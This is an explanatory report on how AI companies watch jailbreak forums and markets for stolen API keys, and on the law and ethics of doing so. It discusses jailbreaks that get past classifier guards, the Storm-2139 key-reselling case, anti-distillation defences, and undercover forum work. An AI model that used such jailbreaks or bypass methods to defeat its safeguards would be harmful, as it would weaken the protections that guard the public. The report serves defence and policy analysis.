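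Bans need more care, because the person who used a jailbreak may be a researcher or a curious teenager. Using a jailbreak from a forum once to request a rude poem is very different from using it for three weeks to ask about nerve agents. A ban also stops the company from seeing what the person does next, unless they return through an account that engineers can link to the old one.

Investigators can still use what they learned from a banned account. Anthropic used its study of 832 accounts banned for hacking to update its classifiers and to look for more of the behaviour typical of high-risk users.

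If the warning concerns illicit distillation, the company can also make the model's answers less useful for training. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic summarises the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text it writes between steps of a task. When Anthropic trained other models on the resulting transcripts, those models gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic says the defence is not yet highly robust against people who try to get around it.

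### Acting at once or protecting the source

A company has little reason to hide that it has seen a jailbreak posted on a public board, but acting on a warning from a closed group can expose the source. If a seller has given a jailbreak to only five people and it stops working the day after one of them shares it with the company, the seller will suspect those five. The analyst who shared it may then lose access to the group and to any later warnings from it.

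As a rough calculation, suppose the group would provide four more warnings over the next year, each of which would prevent ten days of misuse. If acting at once carries a 50% chance of losing access to the group, it adds an expected 20 days of misuse later. Waiting a week for the next scheduled guard update allows seven more days of misuse now. If waiting fully protects the source, it is the better choice unless this jailbreak does nearly three times as much harm per day as the later ones would.

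A working universal jailbreak for biological weapons could do so much harm that no future warning would justify leaving it open for a week. Waiting to fix a jailbreak makes more sense when it produces spam or explicit stories, or when a seller has advertised it but nobody has used it yet.

The company can often act without revealing its source. Engineers can include the fix in a routine update that also blocks several other jailbreaks. They can also use the private tip to decide where to look, then ban accounts based on evidence in the logs. Allied forces did something similar in the Second World War when they sent aircraft over convoys they had already located by breaking codes, so that the aircraft would appear to have found them. The company needs to be sure that the log evidence would justify the ban by itself, or it will have trouble explaining its decision if the customer appeals.

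Another option is to block the harmful answers but leave the accounts open. The owners will see refusals, which are common, and may keep trying. Investigators can then see which other accounts the owners use and whether they switch to a different method. This is much safer than watching while the model keeps helping them, but it works only if the guard catches nearly all their attempts.

### Microsoft and Storm-2139

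In July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using stolen API keys with its Azure OpenAI service. The group responsible, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, resold stolen access to the company's AI services and had built software that let people use the keys without writing code. Microsoft quickly revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards, but continued a slower investigation into who was behind it.

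In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation, which disrupted the service and gave Microsoft a chance to gather evidence about who ran it and how they made money. The seizure also ended any secrecy about the investigation. According to Microsoft's court filings, people connected with the group then tried to delete web pages and a code repository.

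Besides the guessing and blaming that Microsoft read in the group's channels, some members posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails, some from suspected members who accused others in the group.

These messages gave investigators names and relationships to check, but people facing a lawsuit have a reason to accuse someone else. Microsoft hasn't said how much the messages contributed to identifying anyone. The attacks on its lawyers also show that a public response can put a company's staff at risk.

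In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it said lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer cases to police in the United States and abroad.

The stolen keys could have been disabled within hours, but the first names weren't published until seven months after the discovery. A lawsuit is therefore a poor way to stop an attack in progress. Unlike a ban, though, it can take a seller's website offline and make customers wonder whether the seller will be next to talk.

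### Warning other companies and governments

A jailbreak posted for one company's model may work on a rival's, perhaps after some editing. Telling the rival gives it time to test its own model, but also lets more people see the jailbreak. One compromise is to send the full text only to a small guard team and give everyone else a severity score and a general description.

AI companies can share a credible warning through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Companies outside the forum may not receive these warnings. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how quickly warnings spread or how often they prevent attacks.

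Other industries use an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects warnings from its members and passes them on. Banks have had one since 1999. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security, but it was still being planned in early 2026. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a guide in January 2025 to help AI companies report incidents voluntarily.

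Shared names for attacks also help, because two companies may describe the same attack differently. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, the hacking catalogue that Anthropic used to study the 832 banned accounts. ATLAS has an entry for jailbreaks, so a company can label a warning with a term that other companies' software will recognise. The label is too broad to block anything, so a guard team still needs an example of the jailbreak. Since October 2024, MITRE has also run a scheme for participating organisations to exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents.

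Some findings are safe to publish. Anthropic released part of its study of banned accounts through Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which security teams in many industries read. Publishing is too slow to help with a jailbreak already in use, but it can warn companies about changes in how attackers work.

Companies also share information with governments. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had given authorities and industry partners intelligence from the operations it disrupted, where appropriate. It works more closely with government testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. It gave them direct access to its classifiers' scores and spoke with them daily at critical times. The scores helped the testers refine their attacks, so the same access would be dangerous if real attackers had it.

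CNAS wants the US government to create a standing process for jailbreak reports, run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. Officials would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on several companies' models, rate it and decide what to make public. Their responses could range from asking for a fix to cutting off public access. They could also help likely victims strengthen their defences, which would be useful if a fix would take weeks. But a central office would hold a valuable collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need very good security.

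### US legal protection for sharing

The main US law on sharing cyber threat information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing "cyber threat indicators" if they follow its rules, and it exempts such exchanges between companies from antitrust law. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat.

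The act suits some warnings about AI better than others. A stolen API key or the network address of someone using it is much like what security teams have exchanged for years. A jailbreak is harder to classify. The act covers methods of defeating a security control, but it defines those controls as protecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't shut down the system or leak anyone's data. A company could argue that getting past a classifier guard compromises the system's integrity, but that argument is less certain than the one for a stolen key.

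Antitrust law is a concern because the companies with the most useful warnings are competitors. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. That is reassuring for companies sharing technical details, such as an indicator or the text of a jailbreak, but less so for rivals that agree to ban the same customer or delay their models together. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement can set rules for its members, but it can't exempt them from antitrust law because it is a private contract.

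The 2015 act is also temporary. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it in November, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. Unless Congress extends it again, the act will not protect anything a company shares after that date.

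## What does the law allow and require?

Laws on sharing threat information apply once a company has a warning, but other laws govern how an analyst gets one. In the United States, most of the legal risk comes from how the analyst gained access to the computer that held the posts. European law sets strict rules on what a company may record about the people who wrote them. An American company may have to follow both, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

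The most detailed official advice is the US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020), which answers questions from private organisations about watching criminal forums. It covers only federal criminal law, doesn't have the force of law, and assumes that the analyst has no criminal motive. It came out nearly three years before ChatGPT, so it discusses stolen passwords and software vulnerabilities but not jailbreaks.

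### Reading a public page

The Department of Justice says that an analyst who reads and saves open posts without replying to anyone faces "practically no risk" of federal criminal liability. The department makes an exception for forums where people trade sexual images of children, because opening such material on purpose is a crime. Analysts who monitor groups trying to get around image generators' safeguards could come across it, so they need a lawyer's instructions before they start.

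The main US law on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or who exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court settled a long disagreement among courts by ruling that people do not exceed their access just by using it for a forbidden purpose. A Georgia police sergeant had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. He broke his department's rules but not the CFAA, because he was entitled to use that database. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. By that reasoning, a page that anyone can open has no access barrier.

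Britain's equivalent is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 makes it an offence to use a computer to try to access programs or data that you know you have no authority to access. The maximum sentence is two years. A 2013 directive requires EU countries to punish unauthorised access, but only when the intruder gets past a security measure. Reading a page that its owner shows to every visitor is legal under all of these laws.

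### Keeping a record of who posted

The GDPR matters once the analyst saves something. A forum username is personal data if someone could use it, alone or with other information, to identify a person, even when the post is public. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, wrote its recommendations in *Réutilisateurs de données publiées sur Internet* (2024) for anyone who collects freely accessible personal data for their own purposes, including what people share on social networks.

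A company needs a legal basis for collecting forum members' personal data. It can't realistically ask thousands of people for consent, so it will normally rely on "legitimate interest". It must then name a lawful purpose, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and weigh the purpose against the effect on the people concerned. The GDPR's preamble lists network and information security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Looking for jailbreaks that get past a classifier guard is a similar purpose, so a company should have little trouble showing that its purpose is lawful.

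A company could have more trouble showing that it needs everything it collects. In the earlier example of the intelligence cycle, the hired firm could probably justify searching all 12,000 posts and keeping the text of the 1,000 that offered a method. It probably couldn't justify building a file on every author, because the guard team has no use for those files.

A company that gets someone's personal data from another source must normally tell that person within a month. It is exempt if telling them would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the work. An AI company would seriously impair its monitoring, for example, if it told a seller it was watching them. The company must still protect people's rights in other ways, such as publishing a general notice about its monitoring. The notice could name the kinds of site the company watches without revealing which groups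 its analysts have joined.

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. The text of a working jailbreak usually doesn't identify anyone, and it can be useful for years because old jailbreaks sometimes work on new models. A seller's username might be useful for some months while analysts watch for the next offer. The company has no reason to keep the names of people whose posts turned out to be jokes.

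Article 10 of the GDPR is the hardest rule to satisfy. It bars private organisations from processing data about criminal convictions and offences unless EU or national law authorises it. A note that a particular person sells stolen API keys could easily fall under this rule, although it is unclear how far the rule covers mere suspicion. National laws differ. Dutch law lets a company record offences against itself or its staff, including offences it has factual reasons to expect. That would support keeping a file on someone selling stolen keys to the company's own service, but less clearly on someone selling keys to a competitor's service. Where national law gives no such permission, a company would be safer keeping only the method and technical indicators and giving the seller's identity to the police.

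Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has made this kind of work easier. Its Data Protection Act 2018 counts information about alleged offences as offence data, but lets organisations process it when necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts, usually provided they have a written policy. They also don't have to notify people if doing so would be likely to prejudice that aim. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the weighing step for work that is necessary to prevent or detect crime. The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and California's privacy act largely excludes information that people have made public themselves.

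### Scraping a site in bulk

Firms that monitor many forums use scrapers, programs that copy pages automatically. The leading US case on scraping is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit, and LinkedIn ordered it to stop in 2017. A federal appeals court sided with hiQ in 2019, and the Department of Justice cites that ruling. The Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider the case after *Van Buren*, and in April 2022 the appeals court sided with hiQ again. It found that scraping public pages probably doesn't violate the CFAA, even after the owner has objected.

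hiQ still lost in the end. In November 2022, a lower court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and by having contractors create fake profiles. The companies settled the next month, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a ban on further scraping. The case is therefore reassuring about prison but not about lawsuits. Much depends on whether the scraper ever agreed to the site's terms. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms didn't forbid a data company from scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out.

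Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic raises similar questions about platform terms. Reddit sued in San Francisco on 4 June 2025, accusing Anthropic of scraping Reddit posts to train its models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026). All of Reddit's claims are under state law. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) lists them as breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, in this case Reddit's servers), tortious interference with contract, and unfair competition.

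Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims and that federal copyright law overrode them. At a hearing in March 2026, the parties disputed whether the ban on scraping in Reddit's terms made its claims different from copyright claims. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit’s Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson pressed Anthropic's lawyer on his argument that scraping amounts to copying. On 30 March she sent the case back to San Francisco Superior Court, without deciding whether Anthropic did anything wrong. According to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026), her court found that the claims arose from alleged breaches of limits on "the method and purpose of access", and from alleged strain on servers, interference with privacy promises to users,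 and false statements by Anthropic.

Security monitoring differs from this dispute mainly in its purpose and scale. A company training a model wants as much text as possible for a product it sells, while a monitor keeps only a few posts about attacks. Trespass claims of this kind in California also require some harm to the computer system. A firm that copies 12,000 posts a month makes about 400 requests a day if each post needs one, which wouldn't slow a large website.

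However, a good purpose may not protect a monitor from the contract claim. A security firm that has agreed to terms banning all automated collection breaks them by scraping the site, just as a company collecting training data would. The privacy claim could also apply if the firm keeps posts after their authors have deleted them. A firm can avoid most of this risk by getting the site's permission or paying for its official API. This works for Reddit but not for a criminal marketplace, though the marketplace's owners are unlikely to sue.

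EU copyright law lets people copy text they can lawfully access for automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved that right. Britain's equivalent covers only non-commercial research, so a commercial intelligence firm can't rely on it. Whether scraping against a site's terms is a crime is also less clear in Britain, because the offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 doesn't require bypassing a technical barrier. In the EU, the GDPR is usually the greater concern, since a firm that copies a whole forum to find ten posts has to justify collecting the rest.

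### Joining a closed group under an invented name

According to the Department of Justice, using an invented identity to enter and talk on a forum isn't a federal crime in itself, provided the analyst gets in by authorised means and doesn't use it to commit fraud or another crime. The analyst must not impersonate a real person without permission or claim to be a government official. The department considers a login issued by the forum's operators the safest way in.

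*Van Buren* probably makes this safer still, because an analyst whose account an administrator has approved is authorized to use the forum, even if the administrator would have rejected an analyst who gave their real job. But the Supreme Court left open whether a written rule can make access unauthorized or only a technical barrier can, so a forum rule against security researchers might still matter. In its settlement with LinkedIn, hiQ also accepted that LinkedIn could establish CFAA liability for hiQ's use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. The settlement sets no precedent, but an analyst should be more careful about using a fake account on a mainstream platform than on a criminal forum.

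The analyst's actions after getting in carry more risk. General questions, such as whether anyone has a jailbreak that works on a new model, create little legal risk. Asking a member to steal an API key could be the crime of solicitation. Even harmless questions can attract the attention of police, who watch the same forums and may not be able to tell an analyst from a customer.

Closed groups often expect members to keep contributing, and some forums demand malware or stolen data before they admit anyone. The Department of Justice warns against giving members any true and useful information that could help them commit a crime, because an analyst who does so could be guilty of aiding and abetting. An agreement between the analyst and a member that one of them will break into a computer can be a conspiracy under the CFAA, even if nobody acts on it.

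This advice is hard to apply to jailbreaks. If an analyst shares a working jailbreak to build trust and another member uses it to write an explicit story, there may be no crime to assist, but there is one if the member uses it to write ransomware. The analyst can't control which happens, so the best rule is to share nothing that works. An AI company could instead offer an old jailbreak that its own safeguards already block, but that jailbreak might still work on a rival's model.

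The department also recommends written "rules of engagement", approved by lawyers, that set out what analysts may do. It advises analysts to record what they did and why, which would help prove their intentions if they were investigated. It also suggests getting to know the local FBI and Secret Service offices beforehand, and promptly reporting any planned or ongoing computer crime.

In Britain, a prosecutor could argue that an administrator's consent doesn't count if the analyst lied to get it, and nothing in the Computer Misuse Act directly settles whether that's right. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person also commits an offence by doing something that could help a crime if they believe that the crime will happen and that what they do will help it. Acting reasonably is a defence.

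In the EU, silently observing a forum is much easier to defend than talking to its members undercover. When a company collects personal data directly from people, the GDPR normally requires it to tell them at that moment who is collecting the data and why. The exceptions for when telling people would take disproportionate effort or defeat the purpose apply only to data from other sources. An analyst who questions a seller under an invented name therefore can't comply without ending the operation. National laws can create exceptions, as British law does for preventing crime, so the company needs to check for one in each country where its analysts or the people they question are.

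### Using someone else's login

Entering a forum with a stolen password or by exploiting a flaw in its software could violate both the CFAA and the federal law on access device fraud. The Department of Justice makes no exception for forums run by criminals. The law is less clear about using a login that a member has lent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US appeals court held that a company could no longer rely on users' permission once Facebook had told it to stay out.

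Analysts who investigate proxy resellers could break these rules unintentionally. For example, an analyst might buy a day's access from a reseller to find out which accounts it uses. An AI company can authorise that test on its own service, though it should avoid the stored files of anyone whose account was stolen. If the reseller sends the request to a rival's model through a stolen key, the analyst is using someone else's login at their expense. The analyst should therefore choose one of the client's models or ask the other company first.

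In 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, which means testing, investigating or fixing security flaws. An analyst who borrows a password to read a seller's messages isn't obviously doing any of these. The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so it doesn't prevent a private lawsuit.

British law is stricter in practice. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* notes that entering attackers' systems to understand their campaigns is standard practice in the global security industry but remains a crime in Britain. When one researcher told a senior police officer about accessing a criminal's network during an investigation, the officer said not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. A company can't get insurance or instruct its staff based on that kind of assurance.

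Campaigners have asked for a change to the Computer Misuse Act since January 2020, according to Computer Weekly. On 3 December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities (Computing, *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*). A member of parliament then asked whether the defence would also cover people who do threat intelligence work, and Jarvis replied on 23 February 2026 that the government was reviewing the act (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). The next day, the opposition proposed requiring ministers to review within a year whether a defence was needed (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026).

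The details leaked in May 2026 were discouraging for forum monitors. According to people briefed on the plans, the defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify. About 300 people hold it, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 working in the field. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, told The Record that rules based on professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The government worries that a broader defence would also protect criminals.

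None of this would protect an analyst who enters a closed forum with a borrowed password. The bill also isn't law yet. Martin (2026) reported on 26 November, in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, that the government expected to introduce it in 2027.

British companies complain that competitors in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have more freedom, and some already send sensitive work abroad. But *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German Informatics Society, recommends changing German law to protect people who report security flaws. Germany's main computer crime offence applies only when someone gets past a protection against access. Using a stolen password would normally count, but reading a public page would not.

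### Buying a jailbreak or a stolen key

Jailbreaks are easier to buy legally than keys. In the United States, buying a software vulnerability or malware isn't generally a crime if the buyer has no criminal intent, and the Department of Justice discusses people who buy vulnerabilities so that the maker can fix them. A company that buys a jailbreak to repair its own guard is doing something very similar. The main exception is software designed to secretly intercept communications, which can be illegal even to possess. A jailbreak is only text, but a seller might include spyware with it.

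Under the EU's 2013 directive, buying hacking tools or passwords is an offence only if the buyer intends someone to use them for a computer crime. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act is similar, so a buyer who wants to fix a model should be safe in both places. It is doubtful whether a jailbreak counts as a hacking tool under these laws, since it changes what a model will write but doesn't let anyone into a computer without permission.

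Federal prosecutors haven't typically charged people for merely trying to buy back their own stolen data, and a security firm can buy it back with the owner's permission. Ownership of a stolen API key is less clear, because the AI company issued it but a customer holds it. If the company can identify the customer from the advertisement, it should ask for their permission before buying the key.

Suppose it can't, and the seller delivers 500 keys, 120 for the company's service and 380 for its rivals'. The company can revoke the 120 immediately. The Department of Justice advises buyers to set aside data that belongs to others, stop looking at it, and promptly contact the police or the owners. Testing whether the 380 work would mean using other people's logins. The company also shouldn't ask for anything in exchange for returning them, because the owners could take that for extortion. If it knew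 beforehand that the batch included other companies' keys, investigators would be more likely to question its motives.

The seller's identity creates a separate legal risk. US sanctions forbid payments to certain people, groups and governments, and the Treasury can fine a company that didn't know whom it was paying. Sellers are usually anonymous, so a company may be unable to rule out that it is paying someone under sanctions. AI companies do face this risk, since one of the four people Microsoft named in the Storm-2139 case lived in Iran, a country under broad US sanctions. A criminal conviction would require proof that the buyer broke the sanctions wilfully, which is difficult if the buyer didn't know who the seller was. Britain has also been able to fine unknowing buyers since 2022. EU rules generally excuse buyers who neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect that they were breaking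 sanctions.

Paying can also fund further crimes, and it doesn't stop the seller from selling more copies. A company can reduce these risks by asking the seller for a demonstration instead of paying. If it does buy, it should first check sanctions lists and tell the police.

### What the law requires

Most of these laws limit monitoring but don't require it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to an official instruction to watch forums. Its safety and security chapter covers providers of the most advanced models. Under Measure 3.5, companies that sign the code will carry out "appropriate post-market monitoring", which means gathering information about a model after its release. The code's 11 example methods include bug bounties, collecting information about breaches of a model's usage rules, and monitoring software repositories,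 "known malware, public forums, and/or social media for patterns of ...".

Signatories must "take into account" these examples, but the code doesn't require them to use every one. A company that skipped forums could argue that its bug bounty and traffic logs were enough. The phrase "patterns of use" would also cover more than jailbreaks, including ordinary customers describing what they do with a model. But the code elsewhere calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaking, so searching forums for jailbreaks is a natural way to apply the measure.

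A company that finds a serious jailbreak on a forum may then have to reassess its safety framework. Under Measure 1.3, signatories do this if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become materially inadequate, for example because safeguards have become much less effective. A public universal jailbreak for biological weapons could well meet that threshold, but a jailbreak that only produces rude text would not.

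The code is voluntary. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU countries, confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The binding duties are in the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the Commission's AI Office can enforce these duties from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for those already on the market.

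Signing still has practical consequences. The European Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code, according to its *General FAQ*. AKD's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies that don't sign have to show that they comply in some other adequate way. Even following the code in full doesn't conclusively prove compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. xAI has therefore accepted the measure that mentions public forums, but it hasn't published any account of monitoring them for jailbreaks.

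Signing the code doesn't exempt a company from the GDPR. A provider that monitors forums to follow Measure 3.5 still needs a legal basis for each username it keeps and must delete each one when it is no longer useful.

The United States has no comparable federal rule. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as passed, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but not to monitor forums. Britain has no general AI law. The EU code's example mentions only public forums, so no AI company has to send analysts into closed groups, where Anthropic is least sure of what it is missing.

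## Is it right for AI companies to watch these communities?

A company can obey every law on monitoring and still treat forum members unfairly. The case for watching them has four premises:

1. Attacks on AI models can do serious harm.
2. Anyone can see the posts.
3. Early warning reduces the harm.
4. Gentler means would not reduce it enough.

Each premise is true of some attacks and some places, so the argument justifies less monitoring than the law allows.

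### Testing the premises

A jailbreak that could help someone make a biological weapon risks serious harm, while one that produces an explicit story is much less serious. Stolen keys and fake sexual images have already hurt people. People can also disagree about what counts as an attack. The "jailbreak" that Amazon reported in Fable 5 began with a request to "review the code for security issues", according to Katie Moussouris (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company that treated everyone who posts such requests as an attacker would be monitoring people doing ordinary security work.

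The risk of serious harm can justify acting even when the motive is unclear. Anthropic blocked biology researchers for hiding their location and purpose, though it didn't know whether they were trying to develop a deadly pathogen, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Blocking them was reasonable because wrongly letting them continue could have led to many deaths. This reasoning is weaker when the potential harm is smaller, so how closely a company watches these communities should depend on how much harm a jailbreak could do.

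The second premise is weaker than it looks. Researchers have long watched people in public parks with few ethical worries, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* warns that online "visibility does not necessarily imply consent". The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) gives its members a chart of questions to ask before a study. These include what privacy a community expects, whatever the site's terms allow, and whether someone would be harmed if a post were linked to them.

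Other researchers give more weight to the fact that posts are public. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of police action against services that knock websites offline for a fee, assumes that users know everyone can see their public posts. Its researchers didn't ask for consent because sending thousands of messages could have looked like spam. But they analysed the posts collectively and paraphrased every quotation, so in practice the two views lead to much the same behaviour.

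The argument that forum posts are public also applies only to single posts. Anyone can read what a member wrote last night, but it takes a scraper to assemble everything that member wrote in three years, including the one time they mentioned their employer. Posts in closed groups aren't public, so a company needs a stronger reason to enter those groups.

Early warning reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. In 2023, people posted jailbreaks for months before a version of GPT-3.5 resisted them. A company that collects posts but doesn't fix the model has intruded on the people who wrote them without reducing harm, so it shouldn't collect more posts than its staff can test and act on.

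Many companies have barely tried gentler means, such as channels for reporting flaws. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The team thinks such confusion helps explain why many jailbreaks end up on social media. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found 96 AI vendors with no channel for reporting flaws and seven that refuse reports about AI, so those companies can't claim that gentler means have failed.

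However, someone who sells stolen keys makes money by keeping quiet, and a better reporting form won't change that. The fourth premise therefore holds for sellers and thieves but is doubtful for hobbyists and researchers, many of whom might report a jailbreak if they knew how.

### Researchers, artists and minors

Most of the people a company watches may be harmless. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) draws on interviews with people who deliberately make language models fail, and describes the activity as limit-seeking and non-malicious. A 2023 preprint with the same title gives the number of interviews as 28 and adds that a few enthusiasts' public collections of jailbreaks became a resource for model developers, so AI companies have benefited from some of the people they now watch. The researchers chose whom to interview, so the study can't show what share of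 any forum is harmless.

Automated collection also picks up communities that have little to do with crime. *TeleHunt* (2026) tested ways of finding criminal groups on Telegram by starting from 86 known communities and expanding the search. In two weeks, the software found 6,022 communities. It classified 3,471 as cybercriminal, but not the other 2,551 (42%).

An analyst who stores names found in such a search may label innocent people as criminals. *Entanglement* (2022), which studied links to cybercrime on a forum about internet marketing, lists this among the possible harms of its own research, along with profiling and unwanted attention from the police. Hughes and colleagues call the connection between discussions and illegal activity uncertain even on forums devoted to cybercrime. That connection must be even weaker on a server where people share prompts for fiction.

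Monitoring requires particular care with minors. Discord accepts users from the age of 13, and an analyst usually can't tell a 15-year-old from an adult by their posts. A security firm shouldn't still have a file on someone at 25 because they copied a jailbreak to impress friends as a teenager.

The best reply to this objection is that most of the harm comes from keeping names and acting on them. A company that saves a jailbreak without its author's username does the author little harm. It can also require more evidence than a forum post before banning anyone. Mistaken bans can hurt users. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, an unverified post on OpenAI's forum, a student described losing experiment notes and discussions of papers. The student blamed a system error in June 2026, not forum monitoring.

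### Does being watched silence people?

After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in 2013, visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorist groups and their techniques fell by nearly 30%, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016). Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so the fall suggests that fear deterred innocent readers. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as changes in news coverage.

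Experiments deal with that problem better. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks and randomly chose which ones mentioned data tracking. After such a reminder, people's comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and the odds that they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information fell by 13%. But people who happened to receive more reminders weren't consistently less comfortable overall, so the effect may have been brief.

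The reminders barely changed how much people felt watched, because most already felt that way. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people who thought they were alone discover an observer. In follow-up discussions, some participants said they held back less in the study than in daily life because they trusted the university that ran it.

Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan for *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*. A reminder of government surveillance reduced answers to sensitive questions by about three percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who didn't. If well-informed people are generally more cautious, monitoring might deter skilled jailbreak researchers more than casual users. But forum members usually risk only losing an account, a much smaller penalty than the prison sentence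 Kazakhs may risk by criticising their government.

The evidence closest to AI comes from Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024). *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public interest work. It also describes colleagues who shared findings only with close contacts or studied milder attacks to avoid trouble. These reports come from informal discussions, and the paper omits most details to protect the people involved. Nothing suggests that forum monitoring led to the suspensions, but a company that reads forums could easily learn from them who published a jailbreak.

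In December 2025, Reddit banned a community devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT, and X announced terms that would forbid jailbreaking from January 2026 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). People who lose a public place to talk may move to private servers, where companies will find it harder to read their posts without going undercover. AI companies therefore have a practical as well as a moral reason not to frighten honest researchers.

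Monitoring is partly meant to silence sellers, so its silencing effect counts against it only when it also silences honest people. A company can promise in writing not to ban or sue anyone for publishing a jailbreak responsibly. That may not reassure everyone, since an assurance of privacy had no detectable effect in Karpa's survey. People are more likely to believe the promise if someone outside the company checks that the company keeps it.

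Surveillance can weaken groups as well as individuals. A UN study of campaigners and journalists in 84 states, described in Computer Weekly, found that digital surveillance undermines people's ability to organise. A jailbreak server isn't a human rights group, but its members also rely on mutual trust, and they would trust each other less if they suspected that one of them worked for an AI company.

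### Undercover accounts

An analyst who joins a group under an invented name deceives its members. On a criminal forum this is a minor wrong, because nearly everyone there uses a false name and expects others to do the same. Deceiving 40 hobbyists who have become friends is worse, especially if they tell the analyst about their lives.

Academic researchers disagree about how far to go when studying criminal forums. For *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of tools that disguise malware, researchers paid to enter parts of a forum but bought nothing else and spoke to nobody. They replaced members' pseudonyms and slightly altered quotations so that readers couldn't search for the originals. For *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023), researchers also talked to members at times to gain access, and a university ethics board approved the project. Both teams gave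 money to people who run criminal forums, which is hard to justify unless the information is valuable and unavailable elsewhere.

Analysts who talk to forum members also risk encouraging the attacks they came to observe. Suppose five firms each send an analyst to ask whether anyone has a jailbreak for a new model. A skilled member may see five potential customers and spend a weekend making a jailbreak, and the firms would then be reporting a threat they helped create.

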